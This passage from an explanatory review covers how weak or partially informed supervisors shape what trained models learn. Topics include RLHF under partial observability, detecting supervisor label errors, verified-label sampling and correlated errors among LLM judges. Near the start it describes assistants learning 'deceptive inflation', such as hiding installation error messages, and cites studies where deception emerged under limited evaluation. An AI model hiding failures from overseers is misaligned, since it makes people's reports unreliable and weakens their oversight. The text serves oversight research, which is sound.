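G_obs(s) = the average of G over what the human believes may have happened, given O(s)

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and that a user who sees no error message believes there is an 80 percent chance that the installation worked. The user then values any attempt with a short, clean log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. The assistant can also print a long log that proves the installation worked, but having to read it reduces the value to the user by 0.2.

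| Attempt | True value | Value to the user who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a short log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Success with a long log | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failure with the error shown | −1 | −1 |
| Failure with the error hidden | −1 | 0.6 |

Training rewards the assistant for hiding errors and for printing long logs. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation*, because it makes the results look better than they are, and the second *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if events fully determine what the human sees, and RLHF settles on suboptimal behaviour, that behaviour shows at least one of these faults.

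The reward model in this theory behaves like a human simulator, though its internal workings differ. It has access to everything that happened but returns the value that a person with partial information would assign. The assistant can learn to hide errors without representing anyone's beliefs, as long as attempts with hidden errors scored well. The theory assumes that people hold a fixed belief and don't adjust it to the assistant's habits. If a person knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, which is unrealistic, their estimates would be correct on average and the assistant would have no incentive to deceive.

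Lang and colleagues also cite evidence from practice. In two studies from 2024, by Denison and others and by Wen and others, deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had too little time. They also mention an early experiment in which people misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. In these cases models benefited from their overseers' mistakes, which a model can learn to do by trial and error without predicting what an overseer will think.

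A possible remedy is to work out what the human believed had happened and apply the feedback to that instead of to what really happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea in theory. In the software example, comparisons show that users rate a clean log 1.6 points above a visible error. Developers who know that a clean log makes users 80 percent confident of success can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to recover the true difference of 2 points between success and failure.

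That calculation holds only if a failure is equally bad whether or not the error is visible. If a hidden failure might be worse, there are two unknown values and only one equation, so no number of comparisons can determine them. Lang and colleagues prove that this problem occurs in general. Even when developers know exactly what people believe, the feedback sometimes determines the true values up to a constant, but sometimes leaves them so ambiguous that the resulting behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

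## How can one tell which errors a student will learn?

With enough supervisor labels, a developer can find out exactly what a student will learn to predict, but the labels alone don't show which of those predictions will be wrong.

Li and Cai make this point by constructing two worlds. Let u, v and z be independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1. One supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v and the other's are −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The truth is 0.5u + v in one world and its negative, −0.5u − v, in the other. The table gives the mean squared errors.

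| | Truth is 0.5u + v | Truth is −0.5u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The two worlds have identical inputs, labels and trained students, but differ in which supervisor is better. Any method that relies only on the inputs, labels and students will therefore misjudge whether a student improves on its supervisor at least half the time in one of the worlds. A single exact true label would be enough to tell the worlds apart, because the two possible truths have opposite signs for every input. Comparing the supervisors doesn't help, because it shows only how their errors differ, and any error they share cancels out.

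Im and Grigas prove a similar limit for classification. In the worst case, a method's error rate is at least ρ/16 above the best possible rate, however many supervisor labels it has. In the theorem, ρ is an upper limit on the sum of an input's two flip rates, though they loosely call it the average noise rate.

The proof uses three kinds of input, which we can think of as essays that certainly pass, essays that certainly fail, and borderline essays. With ρ = 0.4, 62.5 percent of borderline essays deserve to pass in one scenario, and the teacher fails a fifth of those. In the other scenario, only 37.5 percent deserve to pass, and the teacher passes a fifth of the rest. The teacher passes half of the borderline essays in both scenarios, so the marks are the same although the best answer is different. The clear-cut essays don't help tell the two scenarios apart, because the teacher's flip rates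 on them need not apply to borderline ones. The bound disappears under assumptions that rule out such cases, for example strictly instance-dependent noise.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the unavoidable error more precisely. For two classes, they measure how much of the true signal survives at an input x by

(η̄(x) − ½) ÷ (η(x) − ½)

and count negative values as zero. The signal is zero wherever the most likely supervisor label differs from the most likely true label. For a student that sees the marking form, the signal is 0.9 on usual forms and zero on swapped ones, which make up 20 percent of the essays. That is also the student's error rate. Someone who knew which forms were unreliable, but not how they affected the marks, could guess at random on them and halve this error. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only supervisor labels can guarantee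 a better result.

### Testing a suspected cause

A developer who suspects a cause can check whether it helps to predict the supervisor:

1. Train one predictor of the supervisor's labels on the student's ordinary inputs.
2. Train another on the same inputs plus the suspected cause.
3. Compare their log losses on supervisor labels that neither has seen.

Both predictors should be at least as capable as the student, since a weaker model could miss a pattern that the student would find. In the swapped-forms example, adding the form lowers the loss from 0.76 bits to 0.32.

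The improvement shows that the marking form affects the marks, but it doesn't show whether the form makes them wrong. Suppose pupils answer a single true-or-false question, and one paper in five asks the opposite question. The teacher mismarks 5 percent of the ordinary papers and 10 percent of the reversed ones. If a pupil writes "true", which is the right answer on the ordinary paper, the teacher marks it correct 95 percent of the time on ordinary papers and 10 percent on reversed ones. A good essay had the same rates on the two marking forms, so the loss again falls from 0.76 bits to 0.32. But seeing which paper the pupil had raises the student's accuracy from 80 to 100 percent, whereas seeing the marking form lowered it from 100 to 80.

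A feature can also carry both truth and error, as an annotator's ID might.

A loss that doesn't improve is also ambiguous, because the suspected cause may have no effect or the other inputs may already reveal it. In the second case, the student can learn the error without the extra feature. A developer can tell these cases apart by trying to predict the suspected cause from the other inputs.

### What a few verified labels add

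Finding out whether a feature carries error requires checking some labels against better evidence than the supervisor had. Suppose examiners carefully re-mark 50 of the essays, chosen at random. About 10 will have swapped forms, and the teacher will have marked about 9 of those wrongly. About 2 of the other 40 marks will also be wrong. Any teacher with a 22 percent error rate would make about 11 errors in 50, so the important finding is that about 9 of this teacher's errors fall on the 10 essays with swapped forms.

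If swapped forms had the same 22 percent error rate as the marks overall, nine or more errors in ten would occur in only about one in 100,000 samples. But the best-fitting student's answer depends on whether the error rate on swapped forms exceeds one half, and the evidence for that is weaker. If the rate were exactly one half, nine or more errors in ten would occur about 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 55.5 to 99.7 percent.

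Milder causes are much harder to detect. If the teacher erred on 60 percent of swapped forms, distinguishing that rate from one half would take about 150 verified labels from the group, or 750 chosen at random from all essays. (This allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing the effect.)

Random checks also tend to miss rare causes. If only 2 percent of forms were swapped, a sample of 50 would contain one on average, and 36 percent of samples would contain none. Finding ten swapped forms would take a random sample of about 500 essays. Li and Cai find the same pattern in their theory, where a group that makes up a share p of the inputs adds to the worst-case loss from choosing the wrong supervisors, and this contribution shrinks only as (1 − p)ⁿ with n random clean labels. A developer who already suspects the form can check ten swapped forms directly, without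 drawing a large random sample.

### Searching for causes nobody suspects

If developers don't already suspect a particular cause of error, they can look for groups of inputs that lie close together in the student's internal representation and on which the supervisor is often wrong. They look in the student's representation because a student can most easily copy errors that its own features pick out. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) calls such a group an *error slice* if it is coherent and its loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount. For predicting which errors the student will copy, the relevant cutoff is an error rate of one half. If the supervisor is a trained model, the verified examples should be ones it has not trained on, because deep networks make few errors on their own training data.

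The more groups developers examine, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. Suppose a supervisor errs on 22 percent of inputs everywhere, and developers check ten labels in each of 100 separate groups. At least one group will show six or more errors with a probability of 65 percent. A standard correction for 100 tests requires a result with a probability below 0.05 percent. Even ten errors out of ten would not meet that threshold when testing against an error rate of one half, because their probability at that rate is about 0.1 percent. It is therefore better to use some labels to find a suspicious group and fresh ones to test it.

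It also helps to require that a group be coherent. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random collection of mistakes has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent. Even a coherent group can mislead, because models that do badly on an automatically discovered group often do not do badly on the whole concept it seems to represent, according to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024).

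*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) measured how many annotations it takes to recognize a group from a language model's internal activations, using online comments that people had already sorted into groups. With one simple classifier, a few hundred annotations were enough to recognize comments that mentioned women or Christians, but for comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with, fewer than 1,000 annotations brought little improvement. A carefully tuned neural network did better, recognizing the "disagree" group with 86 percent accuracy after 250 annotations. Having people label the comments the classifier was least sure of worked better than choosing comments at random. These experiments tested only whether a model could recognize known groups and left out the harder step of finding where a supervisor errs.

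### Predicting which labels are wrong

Developers can also train a model to estimate whether each supervisor label is correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) did this using the supervisor's internal activations. They trained the estimator on questions with known answers, applied it to other question sets, and kept only the labels it rated most reliable. With a supervisor that was 43.1 percent accurate, a student with 13 billion parameters reached 80.9 percent on general-knowledge questions, compared with 74.7 percent using randomly chosen supervisor labels and 81.2 percent using the same number of true labels. In chess, a student of the same size reached only 41.5 percent with filtered labels, compared with 54.5 percent with true labels.

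To decide how many labels to keep, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small verified set. If n verified labels have an estimated reliability above some cutoff, the error rate of all labels above it is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

To guarantee an error rate below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, one would need to check about 150 labels above the cutoff, even if all of them proved correct. In one test, the lowest acceptable cutoff kept 16 percent of the supervisor's labels. The formula applies to a cutoff fixed in advance, so trying many cutoffs requires a correction here too.

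The estimator predicts which labels are wrong, not which errors the student would copy. Removing wrong labels can help whether or not the student would copy them, but if the supervisor mislabels nearly every member of a group, the filter may remove the whole group from the training data. The student then has to generalize to that group from the other examples.

### When nobody can check the answer

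All of these methods depend on someone knowing the truth in at least some relevant cases. Checking easier cases can partly substitute for this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one estimator on ordinary maths problems and applied it to harder competition problems. Of the labels it kept, 31 percent were wrong, compared with 2 percent on general-knowledge questions. They could measure this only because the competition problems have known answers. The estimator also worked less well when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

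Asking a second person with the same evidence can't replace checking the truth directly. In the example of the diamond and the camera, somebody would have to open the vault. Doing so in a few cases would be far more useful than collecting many extra opinions about the footage. If nobody can ever open it, an apparently clean result shows only that the supervisor and the checker agree.

### Choosing a response

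Once developers have found a harmful cause, they have several options.

| Response | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the feature | Knowing the cause and removing everything that reveals it | Other inputs reveal the cause, or the feature also carries truth |
| Mix supervisors | Other supervisors that are usually right where one is wrong | The supervisors share a cause of error |
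| Buy verified labels where errors concentrate | Finding the group and having better evidence about it | The group is too rare to find, or nobody can check it |

The confidence loss and early stopping don't require knowing the cause of the errors, but they do little against errors that the student learns early. TRAM uses the record instead of withholding it, but this works only if the record varies with the errors.

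Withholding a feature that predicts the errors doesn't help if the student can estimate that feature from its other inputs. Suppose the school gave swapped forms mostly to one class, and the essays' topics identify that class. A text-only student could then learn to reverse its answers on those topics.

If the form is hidden but the student still sees an imperfect clue to it, such as the earlier batch code, the student can be less accurate than one that sees the form itself.

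Li and Cai's formula implies that deleting a column has no effect if some combination of the remaining columns reproduces it. Each remaining column may look harmless on its own, so the test should try to predict the cause from all of them together. A more capable student may also find clues that an earlier one missed.

Mixing supervisors can keep a student from learning one supervisor's errors, unless most of the supervisors share the cause of those errors. Suppose one supervisor is wrong 90 percent of the time on some group of inputs, and two others are each wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors on the group are independent, a majority vote is wrong 9 percent of the time. Labelling each example with one supervisor chosen at random gives an error rate of 33 percent, which is still low enough for the best-fitting student to answer correctly, as long as it can't see which supervisor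 labelled which example. But if two of the three share the cause, so that each is wrong 90 percent of the time, the majority vote is wrong 82 percent of the time.

With enough independent supervisors, one can estimate their flip rates without any true labels. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that this takes three labels per input whose errors are independent given the true label. For two classes and supervisors with the same flip rates, there are three unknowns: the probability that the true label is positive and the two flip rates. Two labels provide only two independent facts, how often a label is positive and how often both are. A third label adds how often all three are positive. The supervisors must also be better than chance, because otherwise one could swap the meanings of "positive" and "negative" and fit the labels equally well.

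Language models often fall far short of this independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model-based judges choose the better of two responses. The average correlation r between their errors was 0.21. By the standard formula for n correlated measurements,

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

the ten judges provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 judges.

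Other studies find even less independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine judges provided about two effective votes and that the best single judge beat the panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) also finds about two effective votes, from 32 models. The problem extends beyond language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between the two kinds of judge but cannot determine their cause.

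Choosing supervisors for their differences can help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, swapping models ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy for models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had 25 to 56 percent more independent variation. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on that dataset the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models from different companies, at 91.5 percent versus 93.3 percent.

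A low average correlation can also hide a serious problem in one group. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on up to 20 percent of comparisons, choosing cases where judges biased towards one position in the prompt already favoured the answer that would become wrong. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. They recommend measuring shared errors directly, using about 100 trusted labels.

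Buying a few verified labels may do little if developers simply add them to the training data. Of the 1,000 marked essays, 200 are on swapped forms, and 180 of those have wrong marks. Re-marking ten swapped forms leaves about 171 wrong, so the student still learns the error. The school would have to re-mark about 90 before correct marks outnumbered wrong ones. But if ten checks convince the school that the boxes have changed places, it can reverse all 200 marks, leaving only 20 wrong.

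This shortcut works only if the group has a common cause. If the developers have defined the group too broadly, reversing its labels will make many correct ones wrong. Removing the labels or paying for more checks is safer. Using another model to do the checking is cheaper, but it reintroduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that model judges overrate less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given.
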